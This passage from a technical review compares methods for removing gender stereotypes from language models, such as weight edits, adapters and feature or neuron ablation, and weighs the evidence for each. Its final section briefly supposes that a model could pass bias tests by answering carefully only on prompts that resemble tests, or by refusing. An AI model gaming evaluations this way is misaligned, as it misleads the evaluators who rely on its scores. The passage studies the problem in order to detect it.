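The results match the rule in the caption. In Llama 2 13B with $t = 0.05$, the dimensions that are kept hold about 1% of the stereotype covariance and 31% to 46% of the factual covariance. The rule in the main text would have kept mostly stereotype covariance.

Factual gender is concentrated in a few dimensions, while the stereotype is spread over many. So an edit that keeps only 12 to 22 dimensions per layer and deletes 304 to 782 still preserves a substantial part of the factual signal. However, it removes 54% to 69% of the factual covariance in the twelve edited layers.

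The edit also leaves much of the stereotype in the model's output. It removes about 99% of the stereotype covariance in those layers, but $a_s$ falls only by about half, from 0.244 to 0.119. The edit doesn't change what earlier layers and the attention heads contribute.

### How much factual gender survives

The table gives the coefficients for three models. The last two columns show how much of the original $a_s$ and $a_f$ remained after each edit.

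| Model | Edit | $a_s$ | $a_f$ | $b$ (lean to "he") | Stereotype kept | Factual gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.090 | | |
| | DAMA | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.032 | 62% | 66% |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 0.028 | 50% | 55% |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.042 | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.097 | | |
| | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 41% | 50% |
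| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.026 | 40% | 49% |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.023 | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 | | |
| | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.144 | 26% | 27% |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.082 | 32% | 47% |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.051 | 53% | 63% |

2DAMA roughly halves the effect of stereotypes and loses more than a third of the effect of factual gender. A perfectly selective edit would keep 0% of the stereotype effect and 100% of the factual effect, so the separation is modest. In Llama 3, 2DAMA keeps more factual gender than DAMA with LEACE largely because it is a weaker edit. It also keeps more of the stereotype, and its gap between the two columns is smaller.

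DAMA has the lowest $a_s$ in Llama 3 but does the most harm. It also raises the general lean towards "he", $b$, to 0.144. For a word that is female by definition and has no stereotype rating, "he" is then predicted to lead by −0.090 + 0.144, or about 5 percentage points, although "she" is correct. With 2DAMA, "she" leads by 16 points, compared with 25 before any edit. An evaluation based only on $a_s$ would still rank DAMA first. *GKnow* (2026) found that benchmarks for gender bias could also hide a loss of factual gender knowledge when neurons are switched off.

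These coefficients measure differences in probability, so they also shrink if a model moves probability from both "he" and "she" to other words. Holstege and colleagues avoid this by using the odds of "he" against "she", on the same profession data and the same three models. They applied SPLINCE to the last layer's activations while the models ran. In Llama 3, going from a neutral word to one that is male by definition multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0 before any edit, 13.4 after SPLINCE, and 7.7 after LEACE. The same step in the stereotype rating multiplied the odds by 4.0 before the edit and 0.8 after SPLINCE, a slight overcorrection. In both Llama 2 models, the effect of factual gender increased.

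SPLINCE separates the two signals much better than 2DAMA does, although the scales differ. One likely reason is that it protects the factual covariance exactly, even when the signals aren't at right angles. But SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, so the result may depend on editing the last layer.

### Other tasks and translation

On WinoBias, 2DAMA reduced the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 33.6 to 22.9 points in Llama 2 7B, from 35.0 to 27.0 in Llama 2 13B and from 36.8 to 18.7 in Llama 3 8B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.3 to 23.7 in the 7B model and barely changed in the 13B model. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.5% on easy science questions and from 39.9% to 37.9% on hard ones (the paper appears to have swapped the two labels). Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect they edited too many of Llama 3's layers.

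Translation into German or Czech is a harder test of factual gender because their grammar marks gender so often. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, and tested whether it gave professions the correct grammatical gender. In German, 2DAMA reduced the advantage of stereotyped over anti-stereotyped cases from 30.5 to 22.6 points, and the advantage of men over women stayed small, changing from 3.7 to 3.3 points. Without the protected dimensions, the advantage of men grew to 10.0 points.

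The protection was less successful in Czech. The stereotype gap fell from 26.3 to 18.0, but the advantage of men rose from 2.1 to 14.6. Raising $t$ from 0.05 to 1 kept more factual gender and limited that advantage to 7.2 points, but left the stereotype gap at 22.4. In German, the same setting overshot and favoured women by 10.1 points. A standard quality score for translations from English into each language fell by 1 to 2 points out of 100.

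Editing with prompts in one language partly carries over to others. Editing with German prompts reduced the stereotype gap in Russian from 10.2 to 4.0, but men's advantage rose from 25.7 to 31.3. Editing with English prompts reduced the German stereotype gap only from 30.5 to 28.5. These comparisons need some caution because the paper gives the German gap after editing with German prompts as 14.4 in one table and 22.6 in another, apparently for the same edit.

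### LSDM: editing at the occupation word

Cai and colleagues edit the other end of the path. Their Least Square Debias Method, or LSDM, changes feed-forward layers 3 to 8, where the model adds gender associations to the occupation word itself. The columns of $E$ are keys recorded at occupation words, and $V^*$ contains new values that give "he" and "she" equal probability while preserving their total. The columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text. The new matrix minimises

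$$\|\hat W E - V^*\|^2 + \|\hat W K - W K\|^2$$

The first term asks for unbiased values at occupation words, and the second asks for unchanged values everywhere else. Setting the derivative to zero gives the change to the weights:

$$\Delta = (V^* - W E)\,E^T\,(E E^T + K K^T)^{-1}$$

The factor $E^T$ makes the change act on inputs that resemble occupation keys, and the inverse limits the change along directions common in ordinary text. Unlike DAMA's projection, this edit depends on the key. If the key for "king" differs enough from those for "nurse" and "engineer", its value should barely change. LSDM therefore comes closer than DAMA to removing the causal link from "nurse" to gendered outputs.

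Cai and colleagues computed the edit from a sample of Wikipedia and 5,980 sentences that the models themselves had generated about 299 occupations. They tested five models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and report that LSDM reduced the gap between "he" and "she" by 71.4% on average, compared with 40.6% for ordinary fine-tuning towards the same targets. Averaging the individual reductions in their results gives about 59% and 44%, so LSDM's advantage is probably smaller than they state. LSDM also did much less damage to the models. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.6% with LSDM and to 42.9% with fine-tuning.

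The edit's effect depends heavily on the layer. On the profession sentences, the early edit cut GPT-J's gap from 23.4 to 7.5 points, while the same edit in layers 21 to 26 left it at 23.1. By those layers, attention has probably copied the association from the occupation word to the end of the sentence. DAMA can work in upper layers because it edits what those layers add at the last word.

LSDM is hard to compare with 2DAMA because the evidence has two gaps. The profession test used the same 299 occupations as the edit, so it shows that the change carries over to new sentences, but not whether it carries over to new jobs. And none of the capability tests checks which pronoun the model uses after "king" or whether it keeps using a pronoun that the text has already given. Limisiewicz and colleagues had less success with MEMIT, the fact-editing method that LSDM builds on. It lowered $a_s$ in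 LLaMA 7B only from 0.235 to 0.209. They used a random pronoun as the target and tested on new professions, and either choice could explain the difference.

### Further training

A developer can also train the model further instead of calculating new weights. Chintam and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. For each of their searches, they updated only the ten attention heads it had ranked highest. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped versions, training the best set of heads reduced the model's preference for the stereotype from 58% to 55%, while training the whole model gave no improvement. On WinoBias, training the whole model gave an improvement of 4.6%, compared with about 1% for the selected heads.

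Training the whole model also raised perplexity by 44%, compared with about 17% for training only the located heads. Training ten random heads raised it by 17% too, so the smaller increase comes from changing fewer parameters, not from which heads were chosen. Training the located heads kept gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a woman, at its original level. This is encouraging, but bias fell so little that the training was unlikely to damage agreement much.

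Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *UGID*, train the model to process matched sentences in the same way, using only ten pairs of occupations. The sentences $x$ and $x'$ differ in one gendered word, such as "he" or "she". One part of the training goal compares their activations in three middle layers:

$$\sum_t \omega_t\,\|h_t(x) - h_t(x')\|^2$$

The weight $\omega_t$ is the attention from the pronoun to token $t$. In a left-to-right model, every token before the pronoun has the same vector in both sentences, and later tokens get no attention from the pronoun, so only the pronoun's own vector can contribute to the sum. As written, this term trains the model to represent "he" and "she" identically in those layers, which is closer to erasing stated gender than to removing the link from "nurse" to gender.

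To counteract this, Ding and colleagues add six pairs such as "king" and "queen" and train the model to keep its original predictions for them. In Llama 3 8B, the average bias ratio (ideally 1) fell from 9.0 to 1.06 on new prompts, and accuracy on gendered definitions stayed at 100%. Across the paper's main comparisons, that accuracy is always 0%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the test probably has very few items. The paper also describes accuracy collapsing without the six pairs, but its results show 100% for every variant. It reports no test of whether the model keeps to a person's stated pronoun.

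A model can produce balanced outputs while still representing the genders differently internally. When Ding and colleagues removed the terms for activations and attention from UGID, the bias ratio on familiar prompts was 1.03. But the average distance between the activations for the two sentences was 5.22, about the same as the original 5.20. The full method reduced that distance to 0.06.

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, keep the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They collected 3,953 descriptions of gender stereotypes from two datasets. During training, the model sees a task $C$ with and without such a description $B$, and the training penalises the difference between its predictions:

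$$D_{KL}\left(p(y \mid C, B)\,\|\,p(y \mid C)\right)$$

The penalty is zero when the stereotype in the prompt does not influence the answer. Other terms preserve the model's normal answers and pull its predictions towards those it makes after a fair version of the description. The method targets stereotypes stated in the prompt, so any effect on an unstated link, such as "nurse" to "she", has to come from generalisation.

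In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference for stereotyped sentences fell modestly, from 63.4% to 59.4% on CrowS-Pairs and from 70.7% to 68.1% on StereoSet. When a question stated who had done what, accuracy rose slightly, from 81.2% to 82.6%, so the model didn't start ignoring stated facts about people. Lan and colleagues did not test pronouns after words that are gendered by definition.

### Editing weights or activations

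DAMA's edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as projecting the output of each edited layer at every token while the model runs, because $(PW)u = P(Wu)$, so the choice between the two methods is a practical one.

Editing the weights is preferable when a developer publishes a model for others to run and the link between stereotyped cues and gendered outputs is unwanted in every use. Anyone who loads the model gets the edit, with standard software and no extra computation. Chintam and colleagues point out that a run-time method has to intervene at every step, and that someone must decide which activations to change, because removing gender from every token is rarely the goal. LSDM avoids that run-time decision because its edit to the weights responds mainly to occupation words.

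A run-time change is easier to undo than a permanent edit, and it is better when one model has several jobs. An employer could hold the gender signal fixed while the model scores a CV, then restore it when the model writes a summary that needs the applicant's pronouns. A permanent edit also affects unrelated tasks, sometimes badly. In tests by Lan and colleagues, an editing method called BiasEdit cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on hard science questions from 61.3% to 37.7%.

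Acmite's adapter has a switch that turns it on only when an input is similar enough to one of the stored stereotypes. Leaving the adapter on all the time lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy on everyday physics questions from 77.2% to 69.2%. With the switch, accuracy was 76.9%, and the adapter ran on 9% of those questions and about 1% of the maths and science ones.

The switch also makes the results harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.2 points on the maths problems, more than an adapter that runs on 1% of them could cause. On CrowS-Pairs, a looser cutoff turned the adapter on for 97% of Phi-4-mini's inputs but reduced the bias less than the stricter one did. If the strict cutoff sends one sentence of a pair through the adapter and the other through the original model, the score compares two different models, which may explain part of the improvement.

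## Switching off selected features and neurons

Ablation sets chosen neurons or features to zero, or to their average value, while the model runs. 2DAMA's weight edits act on whole layers, and they removed much of the effect of factual gender as well as the effect of stereotypes. Ablation could be more selective, but only if the model uses different neurons or features for the stereotype attached to "nurse" and the factual gender of "king".

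For features, the arithmetic is simple. A sparse autoencoder writes an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Ablating a set $S$ of features gives

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,v_i$$

Projecting out a gender direction changes every activation that has a component along it, whereas ablating a feature changes only the activations in which that feature is active. Suppose a feature has the value 4 at "nurse" and 0 at "king". Ablating it subtracts $4v_i$ at "nurse" and changes nothing at "king". If the feature also has the value 5 at "queen", ablating it removes factual gender along with the stereotype. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to real models.

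### SHIFT and the professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested feature ablation on a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. They trained it on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses in the Bias in Bios biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. Erasure methods such as LEACE can't help here, because the gender and profession labels are identical, so erasing one erases the other.

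Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate with integrated gradients how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67 features.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature most, look at the words whose probability changes most without it, and judge whether it has anything to do with the task. The person rejected 55 of the 67, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
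3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still off.

Marks and colleagues then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They scored each answer twice, once against the person's profession and once against the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". Because the four groups are the same size, these two scores also determine the accuracy for people who fit the stereotype and for those who don't, shown in the last two columns of the table.

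| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier got three quarters of the female professors and male nurses wrong. SHIFT reduced the accuracy gap between them and the male professors and female nurses from 75 points to 8, and retraining reduced it to 4. This is a strong result because retraining on the same one-sided biographies could have brought back the reliance on gender.

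The method depends on features. Marks and colleagues also tried it with neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them, so they gave up judging them by hand and used the gender labels of the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that mattered most for gender. This gave the neurons an unfair advantage, yet with them switched off the classifier still matched gender 73.2% of the time. Picking 55 features in the same way lowered this to 54.3%, no better than with the features a person chose by hand.

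Having a person read every feature is slow. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored the result as

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $A$ is accuracy at predicting the profession, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ belongs to a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 1 means that ablation did as much good as unbiased training data. By this measure, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. On whether a feature concerns gender, the language model agreed with human labels only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It tended to miss features that were related to gender. But when Karvonen and colleagues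 skipped this judgement and ablated all the features they had selected, the scores followed a similar pattern across autoencoders, with a correlation of 0.81.

SHIFT leaves part of the activation unchanged. In Pythia-70M this part, the term $\epsilon(x)$, held 1% to 15% of the variance, and nobody can inspect it feature by feature. The larger limitation is that SHIFT was tested on a classifier of professions, which should never use gender. Like the CV example, the test does not involve factual gender, so it does not show whether Pythia would still write "he" after "the king" with the 55 features off.

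### A faster search, and a problem in larger models

In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper way to find the features, called CircuitLasso. It replaces the gradient calculations with a regression that predicts the profession $y$ from the features $z$ of a single layer:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_a\; L(y,\, a^T z) + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

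$L$ is the prediction error, and the second term penalises large weights in a way that sets most of them to exactly zero. A person then reviews the features with the largest weights and switches off those that correlate with gender. The search ran seven to eight times faster than SHIFT's, taking 107 seconds instead of 908 on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. These times exclude the person's review, which probably takes much longer than either search.

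The comparison also covers models larger than Pythia. The table shows how often each classifier matched the profession on balanced data.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Sparse linear probe | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
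| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

Both methods gave a gender score between 50.1% and 54.0% in all three models, with or without retraining. In the Gemma models, ablation alone reached that score partly by making the classifier worse. Judging by the figures for Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT raised accuracy for female professors and male nurses from about 40% to 71%, but lowered it for male professors and female nurses from 99% to 74%. A sparse linear probe, which predicts the profession from a small number of features, did far better. Retraining corrected the loss of accuracy, so the remaining features must still have contained information about the profession. The original classifier had presumably learned to give them little weight, since gender was enough to get every training example right.

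Yin and colleagues say the gender score measures how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation. But their Pythia figures for SHIFT are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who scored the classifier's answers. A score near 50% therefore shows that the answers no longer follow gender, though gender may still be readable from the activations.

### Evidence that stereotypes can be removed separately

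Shan and Mueller tried the harder task of removing one effect of gender while keeping another. They defined gender as relevant to names but not to professions. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight professions and asked it to write "Male" or "Female" after each item. For each kind of list, they ranked the features in each layer by their estimated effect on the answer. They then set the top 100 to zero at the last token before the label and ran both kinds of list again.

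Shan and Mueller switched off the features they had found using names. This reduced profession bias, measured as the divergence from an even split between men and women, by 6.1%, while the model's accuracy on names rose from 87.3% to 88.0%. They conclude that stereotyping and gender recognition depend on independent mechanisms.

The 6.1% reduction is an average over 41 professions, nearly all of which did not change. The divergence fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors. Those three drops account for 0.041 of the 0.042 fall in the average, from 0.686 to 0.644. So the ablation largely removed the model's preference for one gender in three jobs and left its other stereotypes unchanged. Each profession appeared only eight times in the lists, so the result depends on a few dozen answers at most. The gain on names is also small, about 11 answers out of 1,600.

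The choice of features raises further doubts. Switching off the features behind the profession answers reduced profession bias by only 3.5%, though one would expect them to matter most for it. Switching off features that Shan and Mueller had found with a third task, matching professions with levels of education, reduced gender bias by 9.7%. The strongest features from the name tasks responded to dates and numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller explain this by saying that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence, which it associates with particular groups. That is possible, but the prompts were bare lists with strict formatting rules, and features for numbers and code may simply help the model to produce such lists.

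The effect on fluency fits this second explanation. Shan and Mueller used GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of the answers, which rises when spacing and punctuation become irregular. Switching off the features from the gender and profession task raised perplexity by 70.5%. About 98% of the labels in that task were still valid words, so the damage was mostly to formatting.

Changing the prompt also weakened the separation between gender bias and accuracy on names. When the model had to write the gender label before the name or profession, ablation still reduced bias but now lowered accuracy on names too. That format is a different task, because the model picks a gender first and then finds a name or profession to match.

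Ablation did more obvious harm on the education task. Switching off the highest-ranked features increased the model's divergence from US labour statistics by 75.5%. Before ablation, the model gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always gave them a bachelor's. For counsellors, it went from a master's in 75% of cases to a bachelor's in 86%. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", because the model falls back on the most common answer. Switching off features chosen by their correlation with the answer, instead of their estimated effect, reduced the divergence by 30.7%.

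Even the features chosen for gender and profession affected education. Switching them off reduced gender bias by 3.5% but raised the education divergence by 34%, from 1.692 to 2.266. The name test could not have detected this loss, so good accuracy on names is weak evidence that an ablation has left the model's other knowledge intact.

Two other results support Shan and Mueller's conclusion better than the 6.1% does. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, ablation reduced gender bias by about 24% while accuracy on names rose slightly, although this model recognised the gender of names less reliably to begin with (80.8%). Shan and Mueller also tested Gemma-2-9B on Winogender, a test of identifying whom a pronoun refers to in ordinary sentences. In 240 of its 720 examples, the pronoun conflicts with the gender of most people in the occupation. Ablation raised accuracy on those examples from 69.6% to 79.6%,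 and judging by the overall figures, accuracy on the rest stayed at about 82% to 83%.

This is a substantial improvement on a realistic task. But all four ways of choosing features improved accuracy on the conflicting examples by 9 to 10 points, including one that had slightly increased profession bias in the lists. Either the list test misses much of the stereotype, or the gain on Winogender has little to do with the features that carry the stereotype. Winogender also doesn't test factual gender like that of "the king", since the right answer depends on the meaning of the sentence and the model should ignore the pronoun's gender.

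### Evidence of entanglement

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its test prompts vary both the source of gender and the kind of answer the model has to give. The source may be a pronoun, an explicit word such as "woman", a first name, a noun such as "sister", or a stereotyped cue such as "nurse" or "nurturing person". In the prompts most relevant here, the model has to supply a pronoun ("The nurse is nice, isn't") or name a gender.

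For each kind of prompt, Veloso and Schütze found the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance, then tested it on the other kinds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for pronouns after stereotyped cues recovered 87% to 97% of performance when the prompt stated a gender or gave a name. The circuits for those factual prompts recovered only 55% to 75% of performance on stereotyped ones. When the task was to name a gender, the circuit for stereotyped cues recovered all of the model's performance on prompts with pronouns, more than the 91% that those prompts' own circuit recovered.

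These figures show that the stereotype circuits contain enough to handle factual gender. They are weaker evidence that stereotyped and factual gender are inseparable, because the stereotype circuits may be larger, and a larger circuit recovers more of almost any task. When the task was to name a gender, the circuits for names and for stereotyped cues shared only 8% of their combined connections, yet the stereotype circuit recovered 93% of performance on names. Both numbers make sense if the stereotype circuit is many times larger and contains most of the names circuit.

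The second reason is the choice of contrasting prompts. To trace the stereotype circuits, Veloso and Schütze replaced words such as "nurse" with a word that states the opposite gender. Like the search by Vig and colleagues, this one detects gender whether a word states it or implies it by stereotype, so some of the overlap comes from the method itself.

They also switched off neurons directly in Llama and in Olmo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They ranked the neurons by how much they contributed to naming a gender after a stereotyped cue, then set the top 10 or 50 to zero. The first two rows of the table give the probability of the expected answer as a share of the combined probability of that answer, its opposite and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". The other two rows use DiFair, a set of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit that Zakizadeh and colleagues published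 in 2023 to test bias and gender knowledge together. These rows give the gap in percentage points between the most probable male word and the most probable female word, which should be small when a sentence has no gender cue and large when it has one.

| Test | Llama | Llama, 50 neurons off | Olmo | Olmo, 50 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer, stereotyped prompts | 67.7% | 47.0% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
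| Expected answer, factual prompts | 91.5% | 79.9% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| DiFair gap, no gender cue | 6.5 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| DiFair gap, gender cue | 45.6 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 26.7 |

Switching off 50 random neurons in Llama changed nothing, so the damage comes from the selected ones. The effect does not seem to be selective for stereotypes. The probability of the expected answer fell by 21 points on stereotyped prompts and 12 on factual ones, but the odds of the expected gender against the opposite one, calculated from these averages, fell from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotyped prompts and from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual ones. On stereotyped prompts, most of the lost probability went to the neutral word, whose share rose from 3% to 29%. This is a success if the goal is for the model to use "they" for a nurse of unknown gender.

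In Olmo, both kinds of prompt lost about 7 points. Switching off the first 10 neurons produced the whole reduction on stereotyped prompts, and switching off the other 40 only did further damage on prompts about factual gender.

DiFair gives the clearest evidence of entanglement. In Llama, the gap shrank by two thirds both in sentences with a gender cue and in those without one. In Olmo, it shrank by about half in both. The ablation appears to weaken gender information in general, regardless of its source.

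Neuron 6458 in layer 29 of Olmo promotes "she" and "her" and suppresses "he" and "his". It ranks among the important neurons for pronouns after stereotyped cues, after names and after nouns such as "sister", and setting it to zero weakens "she" in all three cases. Veloso and Schütze compared the 100 most important neurons for pronouns after stereotyped cues with the 100 most important for pronouns after gendered nouns. The two lists shared 70 neurons in Llama and 84 in Olmo.

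To spare the shared neurons, Veloso and Schütze switched off 50 neurons that appeared only in the list for stereotyped cues. This preserved factual gender but did not reduce the stereotype, as the expected answer on stereotyped prompts went from 67.7% to 68.0%. At least with this way of ranking neurons, the ones that affect stereotyped answers are the same ones that affect factual answers.

Ablation can also damage grammar. In sentences that called for a pronoun, switching off five neurons in Olmo cut the personal pronouns among its ten most probable next words from 308 to 130 across the test and raised the verbs from 232 to 344. The damage also depends on the replacement value. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average instead of zero, the expected answer on factual prompts lost only 3 points in Llama but 33 in Olmo. They conclude that neuron ablation is an unreliable way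 to remove bias. Their results support this, although a better choice of neurons or replacement values might do less harm.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious explanation is that features and neurons are different units. Training pushes an autoencoder to separate concepts that share a neuron. The experiment by Marks and colleagues supports this, since switching off 55 features removed far more of the classifier's reliance on gender than switching off 55 neurons. But the features that Shan and Mueller switched off mostly responded to numbers, code and technical language, so it is doubtful that these features isolated a gender stereotype. The circuits in *GKnow* consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, which are coarser units than features or neurons. Two different signals can pass through the same attention head, so circuits that share a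 connection may still use it for different signals.

The tasks also differ, which probably matters a great deal. Shan and Mueller checked factual gender only by asking for the gender of first names. In Llama, 22 of the 100 most important neurons for that task were also among the 100 most important for naming a gender after a stereotyped cue. For nouns such as "sister" and "king", the overlap was 57. A model may process names somewhat separately from ordinary nouns, in which case names are the easiest kind of gender knowledge to preserve. Shan and Mueller's result could then hold for names but not for nouns such as "king".

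Entanglement could also arise from where the ablated parts are in the model. In the causal graph of the nurse example, the arrow from the gender representation to "she" is the same for "nurse" and "queen". A neuron in layer 29 that promotes "she" belongs to that arrow, so switching it off affects the predictions for both words. Removing the stereotype without affecting "queen" would require a change earlier in the model, where it converts the occupation into a gender. Veloso and Schütze chose neurons by their effect on the final answer, which may favour those near the output.

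The two studies used different models, and the results of one are hard to repeat on the other's models. Shan and Mueller wanted to include Llama, but the available autoencoders gave its features attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. Ablation was also not equally selective in Llama and Olmo, and the middle layers of their circuits rely mostly on attention in Llama and on feed-forward layers in Olmo. Some of the disagreement between the studies could therefore come from Gemma itself.

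Finally, the interventions differed in strength. Shan and Mueller reduced profession bias by 6.1% in their main result, which may be too small a change to damage anything. Switching off only 10 neurons in Llama lowered the expected answer from 67.7% to 63.6% on stereotyped prompts and from 91.5% to 90.1% on factual ones. If Veloso and Schütze had stopped there, their results might have looked like evidence for separability. The 24% reduction in Gemma-2-2B is harder to dismiss as too weak to cause damage, though names were again the only check.

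The evidence for entanglement is stronger for neurons than for features, because it covers more kinds of factual gender and includes a direct attempt to find neurons that serve only the stereotype. Shan and Mueller have not shown that switching off features can remove a large part of a gender stereotype while the model still predicts "he" after "the king", but none of these studies rules it out.

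### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would compare features and neurons in the same model and on the same prompts. Gemma-2-9B would be suitable because good autoencoders exist for it. The prompts could come from *GKnow*, with some using stereotyped occupations and others using names, gendered nouns or stated pronouns. They should also include sentences in which the stereotype conflicts with the stated gender, such as "The nurse put on his coat because". The search for features and neurons that carry the stereotype should contrast "nurse" with "engineer" instead of "man".

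The researchers would then switch off more and more features until the stereotype was half as strong, measured as the difference between "engineer" and "nurse" in the log odds of "he" against "she". They would do the same with neurons and compare how much of the difference between "king" and "queen" each method left. Because both methods would weaken the stereotype equally, this comparison would avoid the problem that one intervention was much weaker than the other. Switching off random features and neurons with similar activity would show how much damage any ablation of that size does, and a test on ordinary text would reveal harm to grammar. Repeating the search separately for early and late layers would show whether the position of the ablated parts matters.

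If switching off features preserved the difference between "king" and "queen" and switching off neurons did not, the choice of unit would explain the dispute. If both preserved names but lost "king" and "queen", Shan and Mueller's use of names would explain it. If both preserved everything at a 6% reduction but lost factual gender at 50%, the size of the reduction would explain it. And if switching off features removed factual gender as quickly as switching off neurons, even in early layers, current autoencoders would not separate factual gender from the stereotype in this model, and developers would need another method to remove the stereotype.

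## Checking whether the link is gone or only hidden

Suppose a developer has edited or retrained a model so that it gives "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that". The path from "nurse" to a gendered output may be gone, or it may still exist without affecting this sentence. A model that still has the path can pass a bias test for several reasons. It may have learned to answer carefully whenever a prompt resembles a known test. It may refuse to answer, and the test may count refusals as fair. Its middle layers may still represent the nurse as a woman while the last layers keep this out of the answer.

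### Refusals and prompts that look like tests

A model's bias score can depend heavily on how the test counts refusals. If a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts and gives stereotyped answers to the other ten, its bias score is 10% when refusals count as fair answers and 100% when they are left out.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, report refusals separately. They work at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including gender, race and caste. The prompts came in seven formats. Some asked outright which of two people should lead a team, and others left a blank to fill in a sentence such as "The ___ person was considered a natural leader". The stereotype score covers only the prompts that a model answered:

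$$SS = \frac{\text{stereotyped choices}}{\text{answered prompts}}$$

A score of 0.5 means no preference. The table compares two of the formats.

| Models and task | Refused | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models, direct decisions | 16.1% | 0.980 |
| All seven models, sentence completion | 9.7% | 0.815 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct decisions | 22.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, sentence completion | 1.6% | 0.574 |

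Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes when a question is direct and reproduce them when it is less obvious. The results for direct decisions do not fit this, because they were more stereotyped than the sentence completions. Refusals hid only a small part of the bias, since the models still gave a stereotyped answer to roughly 82% of all decision prompts, compared with 74% of sentence completions. The conclusion better fits the results of a third format, in which the models had to choose the more plausible of two sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on this task, which means it usually chose against the stereotype.

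The study is good evidence that a score from one format does not predict the score from another. Its main figures combine all nine kinds of bias. For gender alone, the average stereotype score was 0.654. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 3.7% of gender prompts with a negative description but only 0.3% of those with a positive one.

Asking a model to reason before it answers is another common remedy. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, added "Let's think step by step" to the gender questions of four bias tests. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and an answer meaning "unknown", which was always correct. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

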